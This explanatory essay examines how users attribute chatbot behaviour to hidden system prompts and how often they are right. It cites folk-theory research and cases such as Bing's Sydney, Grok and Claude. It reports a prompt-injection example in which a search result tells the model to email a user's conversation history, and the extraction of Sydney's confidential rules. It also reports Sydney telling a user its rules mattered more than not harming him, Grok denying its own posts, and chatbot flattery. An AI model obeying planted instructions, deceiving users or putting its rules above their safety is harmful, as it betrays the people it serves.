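# How users explain AI behaviour by hidden instructions, how often they are right, and what it means for oversight

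## Hidden instructions, the other causes of chatbot behaviour, and folk theories

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it is given. Companies add their own instructions before the user's question, mostly out of the user's sight. When a chatbot gives evasive, curt or strange answers, users often suspect that these instructions are the cause. They piece together an explanation from leaked text, other people's anecdotes and the chatbot's answers to questions about itself. Journalists, auditors and regulators then have to decide how much to trust these explanations.

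Users who explain a chatbot's behaviour by hidden instructions can be right that an instruction exists but wrong that it caused the behaviour. In spring 2026, the instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, included a line against mentioning goblins, which had been turning up oddly often in the models' metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal, the score by which training favours some answers over others. OpenAI added the line afterwards to curb the habit.

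### The system prompt and its rank

A system prompt is text that a company places before the user's messages to steer a model. Neumann, Pi and Singh explain in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) that it applies to the whole conversation, while a user's message mostly concerns the current request. The company that made the model writes one for its own app. A business that builds a product on another company's model writes its own, which OpenAI calls a developer message.

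Northline, an invented railway company, runs its customer-service chatbot on a rented model. In the system prompt, Northline limits answers to three sentences and forbids any discussion of refunds beyond a link to the refunds page. A passenger who asks for a full explanation of how to claim a refund for a cancelled train gets two sentences and a link, because the company's instructions take priority over the passenger's.

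OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the full ranking of instructions. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Next come system-level rules, which only OpenAI can set, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Guidelines come last. They are stylistic defaults that even a hint can override, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Web pages and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. OpenAI trains its models to follow this order but concedes that they do not yet fully do so. A line in a system prompt is therefore good evidence of what a company asked the model to do, but weaker evidence of what the model did.

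Users rarely get to read these instructions. Neumann and colleagues report that most companies keep their prompts confidential and that some instruct the model to refuse requests for the text. Companies can have good reasons for secrecy, such as making safety rules harder to get around. But secrecy also misleads users, and not always by making them too suspicious. They may mistake something a company recently wrote into the prompt for the model's own character.

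### Where else odd behaviour comes from

The opposite error is to blame the prompt for behaviour that has one of many other causes. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) gives a simple account of how these systems work that covers most of these causes. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The company then freezes the result. The effects of this stage that users see are fairly stable, such as out-of-date facts or an occasional passage copied word for word. A frozen model cannot learn from yesterday's conversations, so if a chatbot changes overnight, either the company swapped the model or something around it changed.

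Post-training comes next and gives the model its manner, habits and refusals. Developers train it on worked examples and reward the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. This changes the same weights, the model's internal numbers, that hold its knowledge. Lin stresses that it does not add a removable filter to a neutral core. A stock phrase, or a refusal that always comes on one topic, can look to a user exactly like obedience to a hidden rule. But trained behaviour tends to appear in every product that uses the model, whatever the prompt. It may also be unintended, since OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can teach behaviour at odds with its own specification.

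The harness is the software around the model that handles settings, memory, tools and prompts. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort" in Claude Code, its programming tool, to cut waiting times, and users soon complained that it felt less intelligent. Later that month a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning at every turn in sessions that had once sat idle for over an hour, which made the assistant seem forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes both faults. Ordinary chats have a milder version of the second problem, since ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations and, as OpenAI notes, the user may not know which parts the model can still see.

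Sometimes a chatbot's behaviour changes because a different model is answering. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it put several models behind one name, with a router that passed harder questions to a slower, more deliberate model (Fortune, 2025). The following month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was testing the same kind of switch, message by message, for sensitive and emotional topics (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A user would notice the tone or depth changing in the middle of a chat. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later removed the router for free users and those on the cheapest subscription, and gave them the fastest and cheapest model by default. To them the change would have looked like a general decline in quality.

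Safety systems can also trigger a switch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes automated checks that hand certain requests on cybersecurity or biology to a less capable model, with a notice and a label on the answer. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user who typed nothing suspicious can still trigger one. Anthropic has not always notified users. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards weakened answers to requests about building frontier AI models without telling the user, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. After protests, the company made the safeguard visible.

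Retrieved web pages bring in text that neither the user nor the company wrote. Neumann and colleagues reproduce an example in which a user asks for a basketball score and one of the search results contains an instruction to email the user's conversation history to a stranger. A model that follows the ranking ignores that instruction and gives the score. If the model obeys it instead, the user sees the chatbot do something nobody in the conversation requested. A hidden instruction did cause that behaviour, but an outsider planted it.

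Server faults are harder to recognise. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults degraded Claude's answers. One of them, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists odd characters, broken code and lower-quality answers among the effects. Each fault caused different symptoms on different machines, and Anthropic said the resulting reports "didn't point to any single cause" (quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). The users were right that something had broken. Going by the dates in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company opened its incident about a month after the first fault began on August 5.

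Chance also affects a chatbot's answers. A model produces probabilities for the next token, and the software usually uses them to pick a token at random, so the same question gets different answers. Answers can differ even with the randomness turned off. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a 2025 experiment in which a model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always with the setting that picks the most likely token. It gave 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order slightly changes the sum, and that order depends on how many requests the server is handling together. Answers can therefore change when the server is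 busy, though nothing in the experiment suggests that they get worse.

With so many possible sources, a symptom on its own says little. Suppose a chatbot's answers have become shorter:

| Possible cause | How it would shorten answers | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A line sets a word limit | Answers lengthen when someone removes the line |
| First training or post-training | The examples or rewards favoured brevity | The same model is brief in other products and under other prompts |
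| Harness | A lower effort setting, or lost memory | A changed setting or a fresh session restores the length |
| Router or safeguard | A smaller model answers | Length varies with the topic, or the model's label changes |
| Retrieved page | The page offers little to work with, or contains a planted line | Answers lengthen with web search off |
| Server fault | Some requests go wrong on the way | Only some users or machines show it, and it ends when engineers repair them |
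| Chance | This answer happened to be short | Repeating the question many times gives the usual spread |

Several explanations in the table can be true at once. Anthropic found its model Claude Opus 4.7 too wordy and tried to fix this through training, the prompt and product changes. One change was a line in Claude Code's system prompt that capped most final answers at 100 words. Someone who noticed terser answers that April and guessed there was a hidden word limit would have been right, but the limit was only part of the explanation.

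### Folk theories

Researchers call such guesses folk theories, meaning informal explanations that people build from experience and hearsay to make sense of a system and decide how to act towards it. Someone who believes that a chatbot has been instructed to be brief may start demanding long answers, or switch to a competitor. Lin states explicitly that "folk" describes the mode of explanation, not the sophistication of the person who holds it. A researcher can have both a technical account and an informal one of the same system.

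The Feynman experiment came out of a good example of a folk theory. Engineers had long explained the differences between supposedly identical runs by saying that the parts of a graphics chip work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. This explanation appeared in technical discussions and in at least one research paper. Thinking Machines tested part of it by repeating one large multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip, and got exactly the same result every time. The engineers were right that rounding makes a result depend on the order of the sums, but they were wrong about what changed that order. Their explanation was a folk theory in Lin's sense, since it stretched something true about the machinery into a general account.

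A folk theory can also be correct. Research has given this little attention because, as *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) points out, researchers who collect folk theories are more interested in how users perceive algorithms than in whether the theories are true. What people believe about chatbots, and how those beliefs affect their trust, is a subject of its own, but judging whether a belief is right requires breaking it into its separate claims.

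### Existence, cause and motive

A user who says "They told it to do that" is claiming that a particular hidden instruction was in use, that it caused the behaviour, and that someone wanted the behaviour for a particular reason. These three claims need different kinds of evidence, but people tend to treat evidence for the first as if it proved all three.

The usual evidence that a hidden instruction exists is a leaked prompt, which is hidden text made public without the company intending it, either recited by the model or found in code or web pages. Text from a product's own files is stronger evidence, because a model can recite instructions that it never received. Some companies publish their prompts, which helps, but the published text may not cover every chat. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that for current models the company publishes one version, used in some chats with web search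 turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. The absence of a line from the published text therefore proves little about a chat that used web search. Anyone with access can also rewrite a prompt in minutes, so a leak shows only what was in force in one product at one time. Neumann and colleagues found that within months Claude's prompt went from permitting some creative writing on sexual or violent themes to ruling out graphic content of that kind.

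Showing that a hidden instruction caused a behaviour requires a comparison. The cleanest is an ablation, a test that removes one component, such as a line of a prompt, and measures what changes. The tester asks the same model the same questions many times with and without the line, because answers vary by chance. Anthropic did this with the word limit in Claude Code. Weeks of testing before release had shown no harm. When the company later removed lines one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop in performance with the limit in place, and Anthropic withdrew it. An ablation can therefore miss a real effect if the tests are too narrow. It can also miss one if two causes are each sufficient, since the behaviour remains when only one is removed.

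Outsiders can seldom edit a company's prompt, although OpenAI did publish a command that starts Codex without the goblin line. They mostly have to compare behaviour before and after a known change. This gives weaker evidence than editing the prompt would, because companies change several things in the same weeks. The problems in Claude Code came from three changes that reached different users on different dates, and Anthropic wrote that together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline.

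Evidence of motive has to come from documents and testimony, because measuring a model's answers cannot show what a manager hoped to achieve. For Claude Fable 5, the evidence was in the system card, a long safety report that Anthropic published with the model. It disclosed that the company would limit the model's effectiveness on certain requests without telling the user, and gave as one reason that this "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". This establishes that the weakening was deliberate, but does not settle the further charge, which Goldman quotes from the policy researcher Dean Ball, that the episode made it more credible that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. A company's denials are also testimony, but they come from an interested party. During the faults of 2025, Anthropic stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Its account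 of the faults fits that statement, but outsiders could not inspect the servers.

Northline's chatbot shows that one of the three claims can be true when the others are not. Passengers notice that it will not explain refunds. One of them gets it to recite the line about refunds, posts a screenshot, and concludes that the company is hiding refunds to save money. A Northline engineer then confirms that the line is in the configuration file, so the existence claim is true. She asks the chatbot 100 questions about refunds with the line in place, and it declines to explain in 96 cases. Without the line it declines in 93. Another firm's chatbot, on the same model and with no such line, behaves in the same way, which suggests that post-training had already trained the model to avoid questions about money owed. The cause claim is therefore false, or very nearly so. The emails count against the motive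 claim, since they show that a manager asked for the line after the chatbot had quoted passengers the wrong sums. If he had written that refunds were costing too much, the passenger would have been right about the company's motive but still wrong about why the chatbot would not explain refunds.

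## What studies find about users' beliefs and trust

Research on folk theories of software began with social media, where users' posts were selected by a hidden ranking algorithm, a set of rules that determines which posts each user sees. Many participants in the first studies did not know the algorithm existed.

### Facebook's filter and a rumour about Twitter

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, a group roughly like the US population in age, gender, race and income. They asked each participant whether a story would appear in their feed if a friend posted it for all her friends to see. Twenty-five (62.5%) assumed that it would, because they did not know that Facebook left any posts out. When these participants missed a post, they thought they had scrolled too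 quickly or had not visited often enough.

The researchers then showed participants two columns, one with everything their friends had recently posted and one with only what Facebook had displayed. Seven people discovered that friends they thought were not posting actually were. A few had thought these friends had left Facebook, and others had concluded that a friend was hiding posts from them because the two were not close. They had attributed the missing posts to their friends' choices, when Facebook's software had filtered them out.

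Fifteen participants already knew about the filter. Twelve of them had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, seven had worked out that Facebook held too much material for anyone to see it all, and three had heard about the filter from other people or the news (some gave more than one reason). Everyone who managed a Facebook page or group knew about it, and these participants mentioned the statistics Facebook gave them on how many people each post had reached. How long participants had used Facebook made no noticeable difference. With so few people these patterns are only suggestive, but they fit what a claim about the cause of a chatbot's output requires. Users learn little about what produced a system's output, even after years of looking at it, unless they have something to compare it with.

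A later paper, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), lists ten theories that the participants had about the filter. Users who saw an interface with visible hints about how the filter worked could form theories quickly, and they made plans based on them. Such theories can be wrong, and acting on them can hurt other people. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research on users who blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures. Those users misunderstood the algorithm, which showed the pictures so often because other users liked them.

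People can also have theories about an algorithm that doesn't exist. In February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would start ranking posts by relevance instead of time. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz call the report false in *Algorithms ruin everything* (2017). They collected 102,827 English-language posts with the hashtag #RIPTwitter over five days, classified about 10,000 by hand and trained software to sort the rest. Of the posts classified by hand, 68% were negative about the change and fewer than 1% were positive.

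DeVito and colleagues found a folk theory of what the algorithm would do in only 23% of these posts, even though they counted vague expectations about a system's effects, such as "Algorithms ruin everything". About 31% of those theories named a criterion the algorithm would use, such as popularity, relevance to the user or what Twitter wanted people to see. The Facebook users gave much more specific theories, but they were talking to interviewers about a feed they used every day.

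In these posts, beliefs about Twitter's motives tended to go with beliefs about how its algorithm would work. People who called the change a cash grab mostly expected an algorithm that would show whatever suited Twitter. It is unclear from a single post which belief came first, but someone who already distrusts a company can base a guess about its software on that distrust. Similarly, a chatbot user who believes a company wants to save money could easily conclude that it told the chatbot to be brief.

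Later studies used larger samples. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for the Facebook feed and Twitter from 3,375 people, then used two further samples of about 1,500 each to group the metaphors into underlying theories. Studies like this can show which beliefs are common, but not whether they are true. Mistaken beliefs can harm users. DeVito (2021) describes a user who had to rely on her theory to manage who saw her posts, when the wrong audience could harass or physically threaten her.

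### Theories about chatbots

A chatbot gives users more material for theories than a feed does, because they can question it and watch what changes. For *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) ran focus groups in which ordinary people discussed how chatbots work. They found that participants built their theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", by trying things out and drawing conclusions, and by comparing the chatbot to familiar objects. The theories covered where a chatbot gets its knowledge, what it is like and what users should expect of it, and they shaped how people used it.

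Each of these routes can lead to a mistake. "Machine learning" sounds like something that happens during a conversation, but the model behind most chatbots doesn't change as people talk to it. Experts' phrases can also mislead. Lin points out that "stochastic parrots", now a popular dismissal of language models, began as shorthand for a broad critique of their scale, their data and the harms of human-like text. It became a folk theory when people dropped that argument and used the phrase as a complete account of what the models are.

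Users seem to compare chatbots most often to a search engine or a database. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, participants often assumed that the system was rephrasing online sources or looking things up. That is correct when the chatbot has a search tool and uses it. Without one, the answer comes from patterns learned in training and may have no source. Institutions can make the opposite mistake. Lin quotes a warning in the publisher SAGE's AI policy that a model's knowledge may stop at a specific year, and objects that this overlooks systems that retrieve current information. Whether either belief is right therefore depends on the product, and can change with an update.

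Researchers can rarely check whether users' beliefs about a commercial chatbot are correct, because they do not know how the company has set it up. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using public logs from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. The chatbot could not search the web, run programs or remember earlier conversations, so a request that depended on one of these abilities suggested that the user held a false belief about it.

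The researchers read 500 conversations about the programming language Python and picked out 50 in which at least two of them saw a likely misconception. The most common one, seen in 20 conversations, was that the chatbot could open a link or knew the layout of a particular web page. In 14 conversations, the user asked for checks that would have required running the program.

This evidence is indirect. A user who pastes a link may be testing what happens, and one who demands error-free code may only want better work from the model. Three other members of the team labelled a sample, and their agreement with the original labels was between 0.43 and 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.67 is the usual threshold for moderate agreement. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their categories need refining. They found no strong evidence of mistaken beliefs about the models themselves, rather than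 this chatbot's features, but add that such beliefs are less likely to show in what people type.

Testing a theory by trial and error is also less reliable with a chatbot than with most machines, because the chatbot can confirm a false theory. One of the researchers knew of a user whose assistant had said a task would take several weeks. Weeks later, the user came back and asked how it was going. The assistant could not work between conversations, but its answer had given the user reason to think it could.

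How people explain a strange answer depends partly on their experience. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on nonsensical replies. Users with a background in computer science, or long practice with language models, treated these replies as errors and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced them of its own accord, which unsettled them and added to a wider fear of AI. Someone who believes in hidden instructions could also explain such a reply by assuming the model was following them.

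Users who suspect manipulation are assuming a motive. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied what they call dark patterns, ways of talking that steer people towards beliefs or choices they might not otherwise adopt. They gave 34 participants 11 scenarios, each with one manipulative answer and one neutral answer. Participants readily objected to false authority, commercial bias, intrusive questions and unfounded agreement. They were worse at noticing flattery, politeness and long-windedness, which seemed like normal chatbot behaviour. Ordinary users probably notice less than these participants did, since they have no neutral answer for comparison.

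Participants blamed the company and its developers, the model, or the user, and often said that responsibility was shared or unclear. Shi and colleagues left intent out of their definition because a company may train a model to keep people talking or may produce the same behaviour by accident. A user can therefore be right that the company is responsible for a flattering chatbot but wrong to think that anyone intended the flattery.

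### What users know and want to know about system prompts

Unlike these studies, Neumann and colleagues asked about system prompts directly. They first examined what such prompts contain, using 1,309 they collected in July 2025. Only 32 came from official sources, such as Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft. The rest came from popular public repositories, and 1,107 of those were for bots built for a single purpose, such as teaching beginners German.

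The researchers read 41 prompts line by line and grouped the instructions into themes. They then used a language model to search the whole collection for recurring ideas, and sorted the results into seven topics:

- the AI's role and identity
- its capabilities and special knowledge
- its style of communication
- safety, security and compliance with the law
- deployment and operation, such as the date and the available tools
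- values and principles
- the quality of its answers

All seven appeared in both general-purpose assistants and single-purpose bots. The collection is better evidence of what prompts usually cover than of the prompt any one product uses, because some of the texts were extracted from closed products and the researchers could compare a prompt with a system's code only where the code was public. Prompts also change quickly, as xAI's edits to Grok's prompts within a single week of July 2025 show.

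Of the 109 respondents to the survey that followed, 43.1% knew that system prompts existed, 45% suspected it and 11.9% were unaware. They appear much more aware than the Facebook users of 2015, but the two studies measured awareness differently. Eslami and colleagues asked about Sarah's post without mentioning a filter, which showed what people already assumed. Neumann and colleagues asked about system prompts directly, and people who learn of a mechanism from a questionnaire can easily feel that they suspected it all along.

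Nearly all respondents (98.2%) saw some benefit in system prompts, and 83.5% saw risks. When they divided 100 points among ten possible risks, they gave the most, 16.4 on average, to biased worldviews. Some wrote about companies' motives, mentioning a "hidden agenda" or answers that would benefit the company. Another respondent, who had seen the AI ignore or refuse innocent requests, wrote: "In such a situation I get curious about the system prompt limiting the AI." Post-training could just as well have caused those refusals.

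In all, 89% of respondents wanted some transparency, 67.9% definitely and 21.1% in certain situations, such as when the AI gives medical or legal advice. When asked about formats, 27% chose to see the full text of the prompt. The other 73% did not necessarily object to publication, since full text was still the most popular format offered, ahead of a summary of the whole prompt at 22.8%. Preferences also varied with where the information would appear. Full text was most popular in the settings menu, where 47.2% chose it, while 39.3% preferred a summary at the start of a new chat.

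Among respondents, 73% considered security a valid concern about openness, 57% misuse and 40% political weaponisation, but most wanted transparency anyway. Most (78.9%) also wanted some influence over the prompt, though only 8.3% asked for unrestricted editing. One respondent did not want "to act as a developer for the AI" because they could not tell how their changes would affect its answers.

The sample is small and probably better informed than the public. Respondents rated their own knowledge of AI at 62 out of 100 on average, and 44% used AI at least daily. Even in a random sample of 109, chance could move the 43.1% by about nine percentage points either way. Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded stated preferences, not behaviour. Respondents most often gave trust as their reason for wanting to see prompts, but nobody measured whether they trusted a chatbot more after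 reading one.

### Whether disclosure raises trust

*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, found that their trust in ChatGPT's expertise varied with how often they used it, but had no detectable link with how well they thought they understood it. Good experiences may build trust, or people who already trust ChatGPT may use it more.

People can trust a system more when they have a simpler picture of it. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people go through a hotel booking with ChatGPT and with Google's Gemini, and asked them to draw where their data went. ChatGPT used an outside company's extension for the booking, while Gemini used Google's own. Participants had a simpler and more uniform picture of ChatGPT's arrangement, and they trusted that arrangement more and worried about it less.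 This surprised Wang and colleagues, because people usually trust a company's own services more than third parties' services.

In an early test of disclosure, Eslami and colleagues wrote to the participants in their Facebook study two to six months after revealing the filter to them, and 30 of the 40 replied. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with their feed as before, and six were less satisfied. One had stopped using Facebook and wrote, "I felt like I was being lied to." The follow-up had no comparison group, and the ten who did not reply may have felt differently.

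Still, the initial anger often faded during the first session, because participants could look through the hidden posts and many found them dull, such as birthday greetings between other people. When they could move a sample of posts between "shown" and "hidden", they moved only 17% on average. Eslami and colleagues could show people what the filter did but not its rules, whereas users who read a published system prompt see the rules and have to guess at the effects. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to the two columns would be a set of answers with and without a given instruction.

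Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?* (2016), varied how much explanation students received of how their essays were graded. According to WARC, a marketing research service, 103 students on the online course platform Coursera took part. They marked each other's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the marks to produce a final grade. One group received little explanation, and another read a paragraph on how the grading worked. According to The Living Library, a digest of research on governance, a third group read the paragraph and also saw their raw marks and exactly how the algorithm had changed them.

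The explanation made little difference to trust except among students whose grade was lower than they had expected. With little explanation, these students trusted the system less than other students did. A paragraph of explanation removed that difference, but extra detail about marks and adjustments brought it back.

A chatbot that refuses a reasonable request also disappoints someone's expectations, so Kizilcec's result suggests that a short reason could do more for that person's trust than a long document. The comparison is limited because a grade judges one student, who can dispute specific marks after seeing them, whereas a system prompt is much the same for everyone. His experiment also measured trust but did not test whether the system deserved it. An explanation that reassures disappointed users does not help them if their suspicion was correct.

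Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested how information about language models affects people's views of them. In the first experiment, 470 US adults without specialist knowledge watched either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented the models as machines, tools or companions. People who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. The machine and tool videos did not change those beliefs, but they did affect how people felt about the models and how much they trusted the output. The second experiment measured how people used the models' answers.

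The second experiment, run nine months later with 604 people, confirmed the main result and added a task in which participants looked up facts with a model's help. Those who had seen the machine video, which explained how a model generates text, were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. This loss of trust was an improvement, because those answers were unreliable. If a five-minute video can change beliefs and behaviour, a widely shared story about a secret instruction might too, although Chen and colleagues did not test one.

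Neither Kizilcec nor Chen and colleagues showed participants a system prompt. Neumann and colleagues cite a study by Karny and colleagues, in which participants wrote system prompts, as a sign that users cannot yet tell how a prompt influences a model. Neumann and colleagues also warn that models do not follow their prompts consistently, particularly in long conversations.

If Northline published its whole prompt, a passenger who found the line about refunds would probably trust the chatbot less. If Northline added a sentence about the wrong sums, he would know why a manager wanted the line, but he would still need the engineer's comparison to learn whether the line affects the answer he gets.

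## Asking the chatbot: Bing's Sydney, Grok's excuses and Claude's recited document

Few users see a comparison like the Northline engineer's, so many ask the chatbot itself. Sometimes it recites a text, such as a list of rules, and sometimes it gives a reason for what it did. In three well-known episodes, the recited texts were more reliable than the reasons. Bing's chatbot in 2023 and Claude in 2025 both recited hidden documents that turned out to be largely real, whereas Grok gave contradictory reasons for its suspension from X in August 2025.

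### Sydney's rules and Sydney's hostility

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Within days, Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, obtained a list of rules that called the chatbot "Sydney". *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* reported that another student, Marvin von Hagen, independently confirmed the list. Microsoft then acknowledged that the rules were real and that Sydney was the internal codename of an earlier chat experiment, according to the technology site BGR.

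The list explains several things that users had noticed. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, which was its name in the rules, although they prohibited it from disclosing that name. The rules also required it to open conversations with "This is Bing", turn down jokes that could hurt a group of people, and refuse to reveal the rules themselves, which were "confidential and permanent" according to the text Willison quotes.

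The rules do not explain the chatbot's hostility. They called for answers that were "informative, visual, logical, and actionable". Yet in a two-hour conversation, the chatbot told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It also said it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, as Roose recounted in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. After von Hagen posted the rules on Twitter, it told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you."

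In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post that GeekWire dates to the evening before Roose's column, Microsoft wrote that the chatbot could become repetitive or adopt the wrong tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. It suggested that this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the tone of the person talking to it. Microsoft introduced both explanations with "We believe" and published no tests. But neither involves a hidden rule, and the second fits how language models work.

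An essay on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, similarly compares the chatbot to an improvising actor, who accepts whatever a partner proposes and adds to it. Roose asked about dark desires, and the model continued the scene. The hidden rules may still have mattered on this view, because they were in the model's input before Roose typed anything. The chatbot complained, "I'm tired of being a chat mode", and the rules describe Sydney as "the chat mode of Microsoft Bing Search". The rules probably supplied some of the character's wording without instructing it to be bad-tempered.

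Microsoft's next steps do not show how much the rules contributed, because the company soon limited conversations to five turns but also changed the instructions and made the chatbot end conversations about its feelings.

Bing's problems began before the publicity, although publicity may have made some conversations worse. Fortune (2023) reported on a complaint on Microsoft's website, apparently from November 2022, that described the same problems. By February, the chatbot could find posts about itself through web search, and its threats to von Hagen drew on what he had written. The newsletter Stratechery reproduced the hostile behaviour only by following up on von Hagen's exchange. Its writer had first tried prompts from other people's viral chats without success, and wondered whether Bing was learning or being updated. Updates are a reasonable guess, since Microsoft was releasing changes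 daily, but the difference could also have been chance.

### Grok's suspension

On August 11, 2025, X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the network. X gave no official explanation, according to AFP's *Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025). When the account came back, users asked Grok what had happened.

Grok told some of them that X had suspended it for accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* reports that other replies blamed technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct, or users who had flagged incorrect answers. The Daily Beast quotes an exchange in which one user asked whether the suspension had happened. Grok replied, "No, it's not true," and called the story likely misinformation.

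Grok gave an AFP reporter an answer resembling many users' theories about hidden instructions. It wrote that a July update had "loosened my filters" and pushed it to speak bluntly about Gaza. xAI had changed Grok's instructions that July, but the change had been in the news for weeks, so Grok could have repeated the story without any access to its own settings. Even if the update did make Grok blunter, that would not establish why X suspended the account.

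Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and added that Grok did not know the reason. He had an interest in playing it down, and he did not say what the error was. But he was probably right that Grok did not know. X's staff or its moderation software suspended the account, and nothing suggests that Grok could read their records.

Several news outlets nevertheless built their stories on Grok's answers. The New Arab's *Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide* (2025) gives one of them as fact in its headline. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Chatbot Grok Says It Was Suspended* attributes the same reason to Grok, which is accurate but still treats the chatbot as a source on its own suspension. i24NEWS's *Grok AI chatbot suspended after Gaza comments* implies a cause by placing the suspension after the comments, while The Daily Beast's headline points to hate speech instead.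 Readers' beliefs about the cause could therefore depend on which outlet they read.

Grok has also been wrong about its own posts, which are easier to check than X's reasons. In July 2025 it answered a user in the first person as though it were Musk, then told people that a screenshot of the reply was fabricated. A Spitfire News writer had a screen recording of the original (*Now Grok is lying about its own posts*).

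A news page can repeat a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour as fact. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (August 2026) attributed the explanation to Grok in its headline, but its summary stated without attribution that a prompt-injection glitch, in which outside text takes over a model's instructions, had led to the accusations.

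### Claude's recited document

Willison (2025), in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, describes how Richard Weiss looked for Claude Opus 4.5's system prompt on the day the model was released. He found a section called "soul overview" in what the model presented as its system prompt. Weiss knew the section could be invented, because Claude models often made up sections there. But it was unusually specific, and when he regenerated the answer ten times, the only difference was one missing parenthesis.

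The full document was about 14,000 tokens long and described Claude's intended character and values. Willison saw it but did not write about it until Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed that it was "based on a real document" on which the company had trained Claude. She added that the recited versions were not always completely accurate, though most were close.

Anthropic published a later version as a constitution in January 2026. Both the recited and published texts say near the start that Anthropic "occupies a peculiar position", building a technology that it considers dangerous. The recited version continues, "This isn't cognitive dissonance but rather a calculated bet". In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), that sentence begins, "We don't think this is a contradiction". Askell had said in December that she was still revising the text, so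 such differences do not show that Claude misremembered it. The published version is also far longer, at over 35,000 tokens by the count in *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026).

Claude therefore recited a largely real text but misidentified it as part of the system prompt. Anthropic had used the document in post-training, including the training on worked examples. Anthropic says that Claude models also use the constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible answers, and that it trains later models on the results.

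This difference matters for explaining Claude's behaviour because it is easy to remove a line from a system prompt and test the effect, but removing a document's influence from a trained model would mean training it again. If Northline had rented Claude, a document that Northline did not write would have affected its chatbot.

Training can also affect behaviour that a document never mentions. Askell and colleagues give the example of a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional. A model that learns to follow this rule even when doing so does not help the person might generalise that it cares more about protecting itself than about them. This could affect its behaviour in conversations that have nothing to do with emotions, and a user who searched the document for a line explaining that behaviour would not find one.

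The constitution provides evidence about motives, which leaked rules rarely do. In it, Anthropic gives reasons for most of what it asks of Claude and states that Claude is central to its commercial success. This is still Anthropic's own account of its aims. The company also warns readers to expect a gap between what it intends and how Claude behaves.

### Why a model's explanations are unreliable

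A language model answers questions about itself as it answers any others, by producing likely text. The blog AI Weirdness demonstrated this by asking ChatGPT about an invented conversation in which it had urged a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive, and ChatGPT apologised. The blogger complained that people, including journalists, treat such apologies and explanations as if the chatbot were reflecting on something it had done.

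A true answer requires information that the model can use. Sydney's rules were in the text supplied to the model before each conversation, and Claude had learned its document in training. X's reason for suspending Grok was in neither place, unless somebody had posted it. Similarly, Northline's chatbot could recite the line about refunds, but it had no access to the engineer's finding that removing the line changed almost nothing.

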